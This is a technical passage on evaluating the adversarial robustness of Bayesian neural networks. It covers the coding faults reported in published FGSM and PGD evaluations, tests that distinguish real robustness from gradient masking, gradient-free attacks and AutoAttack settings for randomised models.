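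The journal version of *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, by Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), has the same theorems and still defines FGSM for a BNN through the gradient of the average loss. It does not discuss the coding faults that Feng and colleagues reported in April 2024, probably because the journal received the last revision that February and accepted the article in March, a year before it appeared in an issue. One claim in the abstract is narrower than before. The 2022 abstract says that the expected gradient vanishes even when each sampled network is vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, while the journal abstract says only that the sampled networks' own gradients do not vanish. The introduction still makes the stronger claim that the averaged model is provably robust to gradient-based attacks even when its sampled networks are vulnerable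 to them.

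## Coding faults that leave the attack without a usable gradient

A programming mistake in an attack rarely causes an error message. The attack runs but does less damage than it should, or none, so the network looks robust. In a 2024 audit published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Feng and colleagues searched for such mistakes in the public code behind four papers, including those by Carbone and colleagues and by Bortolussi and colleagues, and found some in every one. They could not examine two other evaluations they list, because neither had published code.

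### A second softmax

An ordinary classifier outputs logits, and attack libraries are written as if every model does. The library's loss function computes the softmax and the logarithm together, which loses less precision than computing them separately. A BNN has to apply the softmax itself because it averages probabilities. If the evaluator passes those averages to the library, the loss function applies a second softmax. Feng and colleagues print two examples, one where the second softmax is in the default loss of the CleverHans attack library and one, from the code for the 2020 experiments, where it is in PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function.

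Write p_k for the mean probability of class k. The second softmax replaces it with

$$q_k = \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}} .$$

Each p_k lies between 0 and 1, so each exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, and the q_k are all fairly similar. With ten classes, a completely confident correct prediction gives the true class q_y = e/(e + 9) = 0.23 and a loss of 1.46. A completely confident wrong prediction gives q_y = 1/(e + 9) = 0.085 and a loss of 2.46. Every other prediction gives a loss between these two. The range is 0.31 to 1.31 for two classes and 3.62 to 4.62 for a hundred. The fault is easy to detect because an accurate ten-class network should have a loss close to zero on most clean images, but with this fault the loss is never below 1.46.

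FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, so a compressed loss only matters if it changes signs. With two classes, the wrong class c has probability 1 − p_y, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{double}} = (q_y - 1)\,\nabla p_y + q_c\,\nabla p_c = -2q_c\,\nabla p_y .$$

The factor q_c always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The correct loss has the gradient −∇p_y / p_y, which is also a positive multiple of −∇p_y. FGSM and PGD therefore each take the same steps with either loss, apart from any differences caused by rounding.

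With more classes, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{double}} = -(1-q_y)\,\nabla p_y + \sum_{c \neq y} q_c\,\nabla p_c .$$

The gradients of all the class probabilities sum to zero, so if the wrong classes all have the same q_c, the last term is −q_c∇p_y and the signs still agree. The q_c values are nearly equal for any confident correct prediction, since every wrong class then has a probability close to zero.

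A second softmax can change the direction of the FGSM step when the prediction is split between classes. Suppose three classes have mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first is the true class, and raising one pixel changes them at rates of +0.01, +0.20 and −0.21. The correctly computed loss has a gradient of −0.02, so FGSM lowers the pixel. With the second softmax the gradient is +0.009, so FGSM raises it. The faulty step is more useful in this example because, over a distance of 0.1, it narrows the true class's lead over the second class from 0.100 to 0.081, while the correct step widens it to 0.119. The second softmax gives extra weight to the most probable wrong class, somewhat as a margin loss does.

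Feng and colleagues argue that the second softmax weakens an attack by making the class probabilities more uniform. This is a problem for attacks that use the size of the gradient or weigh the loss against a penalty for visible change, but the algebra gives little reason to expect a large effect on FGSM.

The second softmax can offset the mistake of averaging losses instead of predictions. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss had a gradient of +0.19, which moved the pixel in the wrong direction. Putting each sample's probabilities through a second softmax before averaging the losses gives a gradient of −0.04, which has the right sign. The extra softmax removes the division by p_s that gave the fooled network so much influence.

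The usual fix is to remove the softmax from the loss and compute the negative logarithm of the mean probability directly. An evaluator who can't edit the library can instead have the BNN return the logarithms of its mean probabilities. The softmax of log p_k is p_k because the probabilities sum to one, so the library then computes the right loss.

### Logits too large for single precision

Very large logits damage the gradient much more. Suppose a single network has two classes, and let m be the true class's logit minus the other class's logit. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p_y) with respect to the true class's logit and +(1 − p_y) with respect to the other, where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class. For a confident network, 1 − p_y is about e^−m.

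Neural networks usually run in single precision, a number format that cannot hold positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. It also cannot distinguish 1 − e^−m from 1 once m exceeds about 17. The computed gradient therefore degrades in two stages:

| Lead of true class | Exact size of both entries | Computed entry, true class | Computed entry, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
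| 90 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, or 0 on some hardware |
| 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 | 0 |

With a lead of 200, both entries are exactly zero. Backpropagation multiplies everything else by them, so the gradient is zero at every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. If the network already classified that image correctly, the evaluator counts this as robustness. PGD without a random start also leaves the image unchanged. With a random start, it only adds noise, unless the noise happens to make the lead much smaller.

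A lead of 20 causes a failure that a check for zero gradients would miss, because the rival's entry stays nonzero while the true class's entry becomes zero. Suppose that raising a pixel raises the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1. The lead grows as the pixel rises, so the attack should lower the pixel. But the computed gradient includes only the rival's positive rate, so the attack raises the pixel instead.

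Averaging over weight samples hides the problem but does not fix it. The gradient of the mean prediction is exactly zero only if every attack sample is saturated, meaning that its probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1. If each of 250 independent samples has a 99% chance of being saturated on some image, all of them are saturated 8% of the time; at 99.9%, this rises to 78%. At 99%, two or three networks typically determine the whole gradient, so an attack that uses 250 samples has the sampling noise of a much smaller one. When every sample is saturated, the BNN's mean prediction is the fraction of networks that choose each class, which stays constant until a network switches class.

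Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large fraction of samples in the networks from the 2020 code, and traced them to very large logits. One possible cause is that the variational code they print draws the initial mean of every weight from a standard normal distribution, without adjusting for layer width. In a layer with 512 inputs, this makes the outputs about 23 times as large as a typical input, and the effect multiplies from layer to layer. Training changes the means, but it creates little pressure to shrink the logits of a network that already classifies its training data correctly.

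They repaired the attack by dividing the logits by 100 while computing the perturbation, then testing the altered images on the original network. A logit lead of 200 becomes 2, the probability of the true class becomes 0.88, and the gradient is usable again. For a single network with two classes, this recovers exactly the gradient signs the original loss would have given without rounding.

For a BNN this repair is only approximate, because dividing the logits changes how much each weight sample contributes to the average and can even change the predicted class. Suppose three samples give the true class logit leads of +50, +50 and −400. The original BNN gives that class a mean probability of 0.67 and classifies the image correctly. Dividing by 100 reduces the leads to +0.5, +0.5 and −4 and the mean probability to 0.42, so the rescaled BNN misclassifies the clean image. Testing on the rescaled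 network would count this error as a successful attack, so the final test has to use the original network.

The choice of 100 is arbitrary. A much smaller divisor may leave some samples saturated, while a much larger one makes every softmax almost linear, so the attack in effect targets the averaged logits, which the deployed model doesn't use. An evaluator can try divisors of 10, 100 and 1,000 and count an image as broken if any of the three attacks fools the original BNN. Switching to double precision helps only partly, because it keeps the rival's entry above zero up to a lead of about 740 but still rounds the true class's entry to zero beyond a lead of about 37. A loss based on the margin between logits avoids the exponentials.

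Feng and colleagues advise monitoring the gradient throughout the attack and say it should never fall to zero. Recording it separately for each weight sample helps identify the cause if it does. If the individual gradients are sizeable and only their average is small, they may be cancelling out across the posterior, as the theorem on vanishing gradients predicts. If the individual gradients are exactly zero, the fault is in the arithmetic. Counting unchanged pixels is a poor substitute on MNIST because most pixels are black, and a step that would darken a black pixel has no effect after clipping, even when the gradient is good.

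### One weight sample and an oversized step

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, added a penalty to BNN training and reported that it made the networks more robust. According to Feng and colleagues, the 2021 evaluation computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network instead of from the mean prediction. The sign of this fault is that the attack fools the network it used much more often than it fools the BNN. The corrected attack draws 20 weight samples, averages their probabilities and differentiates the loss of that average.

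The PGD attack also had a step size far larger than the radius. The audit's text gives it as 10,000 and the printed code as 100,000, but the two have the same effect. PGD adds the step to the current perturbation δ and clips the result to the range from −ε to ε. Once the step size α is at least 2ε, the starting point no longer matters:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big) = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

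at every pixel with a nonzero gradient. Each step throws away the previous perturbation and puts every pixel at one of its two limits. Suppose the loss at one pixel peaks at a change of +0.05 and the radius is 0.16. From −0.16 the gradient points up, so the pixel jumps to +0.16. There the gradient points down, so it jumps back. It never gets any closer to the peak, while PGD with a step of 0.016 would settle beside it. In the log of an attack, this shows up as a loss that jumps up and down between steps and hardly improves when the attack runs for longer.

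The two faults also make each other worse. When the step is too large, the final perturbation is just the sign of the last gradient, which comes from one sampled network, so sampling errors can't cancel between steps.

Feng and colleagues reduced the step size to a tenth of the radius. With 15 steps, a pixel can then travel 1.5 times the radius, which is enough to reach either limit from the original value. They used the public code to train a fully connected BNN on MNIST and attacked it with the original settings and the corrected ones:

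| Radius | Settings | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Original | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| 0.16 | Corrected | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | Original | 25.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | Corrected | 8.6% | 0.04% |

The 2021 paper claimed the largest benefit from its penalty at the smaller radius. Even with all the faults in place, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 11.4% at that radius, so the PGD results alone gave reason to doubt the defence. The faults matter more under FGSM, where correcting them lowers accuracy by 20 points.

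FGSM has no separate step size, so that drop must come from using more weight samples or from removing a second softmax. The algebra above suggests that the additional samples caused it. The corrected function also applies a softmax to the network's sampled outputs, which suggests that those outputs were logits. If the original attack received the same kind of output, it had no second softmax to remove.

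The table does not include a BNN trained without the penalty, so it cannot confirm Feng and colleagues' statement that they found no significant gain from the penalty. It shows only that very little robustness is left. The printed attack functions also do not clip the altered image to the valid pixel range. Unless the code clips it elsewhere, the attacker has slightly more freedom than the threat model allows, and the accuracies are a little too low.

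### Repeating the 2020 attacks

Feng and colleagues also removed the second softmax, rescaled the logits and repeated Carbone and colleagues' MNIST attacks, this time on the loss of the average. They did not publish a corresponding table for Fashion-MNIST.

| Inference method | Evaluation | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Reported in 2020 | – | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC | Re-evaluated | 95.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
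| Variational | Reported in 2020 | – | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational | Re-evaluated | 97.4% | 51.5% | 0.07% |

The clean accuracy of the re-evaluated HMC networks is further evidence that the original FGSM returned most images unchanged. The original FGSM had a small effect on the variational networks, lowering their accuracy by about four points. Even after the repairs, a one-step attack can overstate robustness. In the last row, FGSM leaves the variational networks at 51.5% accuracy, while PGD reduces it to almost zero.

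However, the reported and re-evaluated figures are probably for different radii. The 2020 paper states ε = 0.1. The audit's table gives no radius, but its appendix describes breaking these networks almost completely at ε = 0.3, which is also the default in the printed FGSM function. The original evaluation also used 15 PGD steps, while the audit used 40. A network could lose very little accuracy at 0.1 and nearly all of it at 0.3, so the difference between the rows combines the effects of the repairs and the larger radius.

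For the regularised BNN under the original settings, raising the radius from 0.16 to 0.3 lowered accuracy under FGSM from 44.2% to 25.3%. With the radius kept at 0.16, correcting the code lowered accuracy by about as much. Tripling the radius could therefore account for a large part of the drop in the HMC and variational results.

The larger radius does not explain why random signs did more damage to the HMC network than the original FGSM at 0.1. The audit does not report these networks' accuracy at 0.1 under a correct attack. This could be measured by running the repaired code and, for comparison, the random-sign attack at that radius.

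The later MNIST results of Bortolussi and colleagues at 0.1 cannot fill this gap, because they come from different networks, with a single hidden layer, and a new code repository. The audit's listings come from the older repository, so its findings don't show whether similar faults affected the later results.

### Which fault did the damage

Because Feng and colleagues made all their repairs together, readers can only infer which fault mattered most. The audit describes the 2020 code as averaging gradients, like the formula in the 2020 paper, but the function it prints doesn't show this. That function calls the network once with a chosen number of samples, computes one cross-entropy loss from the single output, and backpropagates. If the network averages its samples before returning them, the function uses the gradient of the loss of the average, apart from the effect of the second softmax.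 The audit doesn't print the code that would show whether the network does this.

Bortolussi and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper, which still contained the 2020 figures, that FGSM and PGD *were* effective when the same architecture was trained by SGD or as a deep ensemble (several networks trained separately and averaged). They took this as a sign that the protection comes from the Bayesian posterior and not from averaging alone. Saturation would produce the same pattern if the BNNs had much larger logits than the other networks. If the same attack code ran on all the networks, a second softmax would not produce this pattern, because it would have weakened the attack on the ensemble too.

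Together with the algebra, this makes saturated logits the most likely reason the 2020 attacks failed. Measuring the logits of all three kinds of network would test this explanation directly, as would making one repair at a time on the same trained BNN, with the same radius and images.

In their audit, Feng and colleagues also report some of these faults in the code for *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a way to train BNNs for robustness. The code contained the second softmax and averaged gradients. Feng and colleagues say that this gave an HMC network a robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, and that they would expect about 6% at the same radius after repairs. But the 6% may not come from the same network, since it is close to the 6.7% they measured at that radius for an HMC network of their own.

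## Tests that tell robustness from gradient masking

When FGSM fails on a BNN, the network may be robust, or the gradient may have pointed the attacker the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues give five signs of bad gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
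- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger radius does not make the attack succeed more often.

They add that these signs may not catch every case. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote a much longer checklist based on similar signs, and warned that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every item on it. The tests can therefore reveal masking, but a network that passes them all may still not be robust. They appear here roughly in order of how much computation they need.

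### Setting up

It helps to run the attack first on a network it should break, such as a deterministic network with the same architecture and training data. If that network keeps high accuracy at a standard radius, the attack code is probably wrong and there is no point in testing the BNN yet.

Feng and colleagues end their audit with seven recommendations for attacking BNNs. Three repeat their code review's lessons: attacking the loss of the average, removing any second softmax, and watching for gradients that fall to zero. Another concerns the switch between training and evaluation mode in deep-learning libraries. In training mode, dropout is on and batch normalisation rescales each image using statistics from its current batch, while in evaluation mode dropout is off and the statistics are fixed.

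A Monte Carlo dropout network has to be evaluated with dropout on and the batch normalization statistics fixed, so the evaluator has to set the two kinds of layer separately. Putting the whole network in evaluation mode makes it deterministic, and putting it all in training mode makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in the batch. The last three recommendations are to increase the perturbation radius, to try a stronger set of attacks if PGD fails, and to design the attack for the whole prediction pipeline.

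All results should be stored image by image, because several of the tests depend on which images each attack causes the network to misclassify. Two attacks can leave the same overall accuracy while causing errors on different images.

### Exactly zero gradients

For each correctly classified image, the evaluator computes the loss gradient for the mean prediction and for each weight sample, then counts the entries that are exactly zero. A few zeros are harmless, because ReLU units and pooling layers pass no gradient through their inactive inputs. If most entries are zero, the gradient is masked.

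Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how much the scale of the logits can affect an attack. They ran 100 steps of PGD on a deterministic CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.031. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and the attack had little effect. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and got a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. In their main results, a version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss left the same network with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.3% on clean images. Their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

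Nonzero gradient entries can still be wrong, as in the earlier example with a lead of 20 logits. To check for this, the evaluator can recompute some gradients in double precision with the same weight samples. If many signs change, rounding errors are determining much of the attack's direction. If the signs stay the same, rounding is probably not the problem, but the gradient can still be noisy or point in a direction that doesn't lead to a successful attack.

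### Larger radii and random noise

An attack should succeed more often as the radius grows, and should eventually reduce accuracy to that of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues point out that this must be possible by a radius of 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, because a change of that size can turn every image into the same grey. If a ten-class network still has 60% accuracy under PGD at that radius, the attack has failed.

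FGSM moves every pixel by the full radius, so it can jump over adversarial examples closer to the original image. An image that FGSM breaks at radius 0.1 may be classified correctly at 0.2, even though the perturbation that worked is still allowed. To correct for this, the evaluator can count an image as broken at every radius above the smallest one that worked. If the model's accuracy under FGSM rises with the radius before this correction, that usually indicates overshooting, while a rise under PGD suggests a fault.

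A collapse in accuracy at a large radius doesn't prove much, since heavy noise can also ruin accuracy, so the accuracy under random noise is worth plotting on the same graph. The gradient may also be useless close to the image, where the network is very confident, and become useful only further away.

In the noise test, the evaluator randomly adds or subtracts ε at each pixel, clips the result as the attack does, and classifies it. A gradient attack of the same size should cause many more misclassifications, and very few images should be misclassified only under noise. The 2020 results of Carbone and colleagues failed this test because noise did more damage than FGSM in three of four comparisons.

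A stricter version searches for the worst noise pattern. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 patterns per image, and Athalye and colleagues mention 100,000 or more. Even this search is weak. For a linear classifier with 784 weights of equal size, the best of 10,000 random sign patterns shifts the score about 14% as much as the exact sign step, and the best of 100,000 only about 16% as much. A gradient attack could lose four fifths of its strength and still beat the search, so beating noise is a minimum requirement.

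With a stochastic network, the evaluator should check the most damaging patterns again with new prediction samples, as with the worst of several seeds.

### One step against many, and random starts

PGD should break more images than FGSM. Carlini and colleagues say that if it breaks fewer, the PGD attack is often incorrect. They suggest plotting the loss at each step, which should improve most of the time, and trying a smaller step size if it doesn't. For a BNN, this loss should be computed on a fixed set of held-out weight samples, because a new draw at each step would make the curve jump even when the attack is working.

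If PGD works best with a step size of 2ε, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 deterministic networks, and compared it with a version that adjusts its own step size. The self-adjusting version was usually stronger. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which the 2ε step worked best. With such a large step, PGD jumps between the limits of the allowed range instead of steadily increasing the loss, which probably helps it leave areas where the gradient is useless.

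Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of attack steps to check that the attack does not get stronger. They say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but that attacks on some networks have needed a million.

Passing this comparison between FGSM and PGD rules out very little, because both attacks use the same gradient code and a fault in that code can weaken both. PGD may beat FGSM by a wide margin even when both are far weaker than they should be.

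Random starts test whether the original image is an unusually bad place to compute the gradient, as it was in the earlier example of two networks with opposite slopes. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well. To give FGSM a random start, the attacker moves to a random point within ε/2 of the image and takes a signed step of ε/2 from there, which keeps the total change within ε.

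If random starts make a large difference to the attack's success, the gradient at the original image was misleading. If they make no difference, the network may be robust, or it may be saturated everywhere within ε, so that the loss is flat wherever the attack starts.

### Three reasons why FGSM fails

An FGSM attack can fail because of gradient masking, because the attacker used too few weight samples, or because the loss curves too much for a single straight step to follow. These problems need different remedies, and an evaluator can often tell them apart by checking how the loss changes along the FGSM step.

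Let δ be the change FGSM makes after clipping. For a fraction t of that change, the gradient predicts a gain in loss of

$$t \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The evaluator compares this with the actual gain for a very small fraction of the step, such as t = 0.01, and for the full step. Both measurements use the loss of the average, first on the attack samples and then on a large set of new samples. Each comparison must use the same weight draws before and after the step, because differences between draws could otherwise hide a small gain.

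Here are some made-up figures for a step with a predicted gain of 0.020 at t = 0.01 and 2.0 at t = 1:

| Problem | Gain at t = 0.01, attack samples | Gain at t = 0.01, new samples | Gain at t = 1, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.019 | 1.8 |
| Too few weight samples | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Curved loss | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect gradient | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

If the attack averages over too few weight samples, the step raises the loss on the sampled networks but not on new ones. If the loss is curved, a small step raises the loss on both the sampled and new networks, but most of the gain disappears as the step grows. If even a tiny step doesn't produce the predicted gain on the sampled networks, the gradient is wrong.

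More than one of these problems can occur at once. The method also cannot detect masking when the gradient is accurate but close to zero. The predicted and actual gains then agree, and both are tiny, as they would be for a robust network. Only an attack that finds adversarial examples some other way can reveal masking in that case.

### What PGD did to networks that withstood FGSM

Feng and colleagues also trained and attacked their own BNNs, which gives a clean comparison between FGSM and PGD. They used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, the weight-space variational inference described earlier, and function-space variational inference, which also adjusts a distribution over the weights but evaluates it by the functions the weights produce. The results below are for a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10.

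Both attacks targeted the loss of the average, with the earlier settings of ten attack samples per step, 40 PGD steps and 100 prediction samples. The table shows accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| | Dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| | Variational, weight space | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| | Variational, function space | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% |
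| | Deterministic | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | HMC | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| | Dropout | 93.0% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| | Variational, weight space | 92.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| | Variational, function space | 92.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| | Deterministic | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| | Variational, weight space | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| | Variational, function space | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
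| | Deterministic | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

On CIFAR-10, function-space inference is 20 points more accurate than the deterministic network under FGSM, but the difference is half a point under PGD, so an evaluator who ran only FGSM would overestimate the robustness it adds. On MNIST, accuracy ranges from 2.6% to 41.9% under FGSM but is close to zero for all five networks under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the deterministic network is more accurate than every BNN under both attacks.

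PGD used the same gradients as FGSM and reduced every network's accuracy below 10%, the level of random guessing. Noise that only randomized the predictions would leave accuracy near 10%, so the gradients must have pointed toward inputs that the networks misclassify. Masking is therefore an unlikely reason for FGSM's failures, which leaves sampling noise and curvature as possible explanations.

The deterministic ResNet-18 has no sampling noise, so the 19-point gap between its FGSM and PGD results must come from PGD following the curved loss more closely. For function-space inference on CIFAR-10, the gap is 39 points. Sampling noise could explain some of this gap, since PGD used 40 times as many gradients as FGSM. Running FGSM with 400 weight samples would show how much. But if ten samples per step were enough, as Feng and colleagues found, curvature is probably the main cause here too.

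Attacks at these radii break an ordinary network almost completely, so a modest benefit from Bayesian inference could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller radii, with different priors and training settings. Accuracy at the smaller radii varied considerably with the random seed and the settings, and they found no marked advantage for BNNs. Comparing two methods at a small radius therefore requires training several networks with each, because a difference between two single networks may be due to chance.

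The HMC results come from a network with only about 100,000 parameters, so they are weak evidence about larger ones. The paper's MNIST figures are also inconsistent. HMC's clean accuracy is 99.3% in the results table but about 96% in the appendix, for a network trained on 10,000 images. The same FGSM figure for dropout, with the same margin of error, appears for two different architectures, so one of the entries is probably a copying mistake. Neither inconsistency changes the comparison between FGSM and PGD.

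### Fixed weights and transferred examples

If a BNN still looks robust under PGD, the evaluator can remove the randomness and restore it in stages. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random values and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If this attack fails too, it is probably not working correctly. For a BNN, the stages could be:

1. Attack a single weight sample, and test the altered image on that same network.
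2. Attack the mean prediction of ten fixed samples, and test on those ten.
3. Attack with new samples at every step, and test on separate prediction samples.

At the usual radii, PGD should break nearly every image in the first stage unless training has made the individual networks robust. If it doesn't, the likely cause is saturated logits or a bug, since averaging can't explain a failure at this stage. If the second stage succeeds and the third fails, the attack may be using too few weight samples, or perturbations that fool one set of networks may not fool others. Increasing the number of attack samples helps distinguish these explanations. If the individual networks are easy to break but their average stays hard to break with many samples, averaging may have added real robustness.

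An evaluator can also create adversarial examples on another network and test them on the BNN. The source network might be the posterior-mean network, a deterministic network with the same architecture, or several such networks together. The attack does not use the BNN's gradient, so masking in the BNN cannot interfere with it. Carlini and colleagues recommend examples that the source network misclassifies with high confidence, since these transfer better than examples just over its decision boundary.

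If transferred examples fool the BNN on images where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack is too weak. A good next step is to start PGD from the transferred image instead of the original. If nothing transfers, the BNN may be robust, or it may just have different weaknesses from the source network.

Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, used this idea as a precaution. They trained small BNNs by variational inference on 5,000 images and ran three 20-step PGD attacks with ε = 0.1. One followed the sign of the expected gradient from a random start, and another followed the gradient itself. The third was ordinary PGD on the posterior-mean network, which they added because the expected gradient might be zero near the test images. They found that the sign attack was consistently stronger than the one that followed the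 gradient itself.

They reported only the strongest result, and repeated the experiment with different variances for the prior over the weights:

| Dataset | Prior variance | Clean | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94.5% | 23.6% |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.8% | 30.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 93.3% | 20.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 83.4% | 6.2% |
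| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 82.7% | 8.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 80.5% | 8.8% |

The MNIST results are much lower than the 50.8% that Bortolussi and colleagues reported for variational inference under PGD at the same radius. The networks and training sets also differ, so the stronger combination of attacks may explain only part of the gap. Because Blaas and Roberts did not break the results down by attack, readers can't tell how often attacking the posterior-mean network produced an adversarial example that the expected-gradient attack missed.

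The networks with a prior variance of 0.01 ignored the input and gave practically the same prediction for every image. Blaas and Roberts also measured how often the predicted class stayed the same under attack, whether or not it was correct, and these networks scored 100%. Robustness figures should therefore always be reported with the clean accuracy.

Loss and accuracy under attack can also give opposite indications of robustness. On MNIST, raising the prior variance from 0.1 to 1 increased the loss from 3.6 to 6.6, but it also increased accuracy from 23.6% to 30.9%. The network made fewer wrong predictions but was probably more confident in them.

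### Searching without gradients

Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. Some, such as ZOO, still depend on the local slope of the loss and, like FGSM, can fail where it is flat. Others change the image at random and keep the changes that help the attack. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

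Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of gradient masking when a gradient-free attack does better than a white-box one, which should rarely happen either on average or on individual images. Croce and Hein found a clear example in a defended CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.5% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image, reduced its accuracy to 35.8%, and a gradient attack with a different loss reduced it to zero. Square Attack therefore showed that the PGD result was unreliable, but still greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

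A small lead for the gradient-free attack is harder to interpret. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks Croce and Hein tested, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. Many of these networks had been trained to resist gradient attacks. The gradient attacks may have got stuck on some images even though the gradient was useful on most of them.

The failure of a gradient-free attack is less reliable evidence than its success, particularly for stochastic networks. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. A random search keeps a change if the loss improves, but when the network samples new weights at every query, the loss can improve by chance. One remedy is to run the search on the mean prediction of a fixed set of weight samples, so that the same image always gets the same prediction. The evaluator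 then tests the final image on new weight samples.

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried three such methods on BNNs. They used ZOO, a substitute network trained to imitate the BNN's predictions, and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random perturbations within the radius and add each to the image.
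2. Query the BNN and score each candidate by its loss.
3. Pick random pairs of candidates and keep the one with the higher score.
4. Combine the winners to make new candidates, and change some of these at random.
5. Repeat for a set number of generations and return the best candidate.

The tests covered five inference methods on 500 images per dataset, with a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. HMC networks trained on MNIST kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm then broke up to 40% of the images that had survived the gradient attacks, which puts the robust accuracy of at least one of these networks below 60%. The substitute network attack also did considerably better than PGD, while ZOO did about as well as PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC, but PGD was the strongest attack for the other inference methods.

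Yuan and colleagues took this as confirmation that the loss gradient of a BNN can be misleading. By the checklist's standard, it is also strong evidence of masking in the HMC networks. Their PGD attack used only five steps and one restart. But five steps were evidently enough when the gradients were good, because the same attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to about 10% for networks using SWAG, a method that fits a bell curve to the weights ordinary training passes through.

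The results don't show why the HMC gradients were poor. Either cancellation across the posterior or saturated logits would explain it. ZOO should do badly in both cases, while the substitute network could do well in both because it has its own gradient. Measuring the gradients of the individual weight samples would help decide between the two explanations.

Yuan and colleagues also note that their HMC networks remained much more robust than ordinary networks are usually reported to be. That conclusion rests on attacks that either avoided the BNN's gradient or used a gradient that was not working. A white-box attack with a repaired gradient could lower the accuracy much further, as it did in Croce and Hein's example.

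### AutoAttack for randomised models

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at 2ε. At preset iterations, they halve the step size if too few steps have raised the loss or if the highest loss has stopped improving, then restart from the image that produced the highest loss. The other two attacks are Square Attack and FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

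One version of PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), defined as

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 10, 8 and 2 and the first class correct, the DLR is −2/8 = −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives the same value, so the size of the logits cannot mask the gradient in the way it does for cross-entropy. A BNN has this protection only in part, because it averages probabilities.

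The 2020 paper changes these settings for randomised models:

| Component | Deterministic models | Randomised models |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | One gradient per step, 100 steps | Average of 20 gradients per step |
| PGD, DLR | Targeted at nine wrong classes in turn | Untargeted, one run, average of 20 gradients per step |
| FAB | Included | Left out |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 1,000 iterations, each averaging 20 forward passes |

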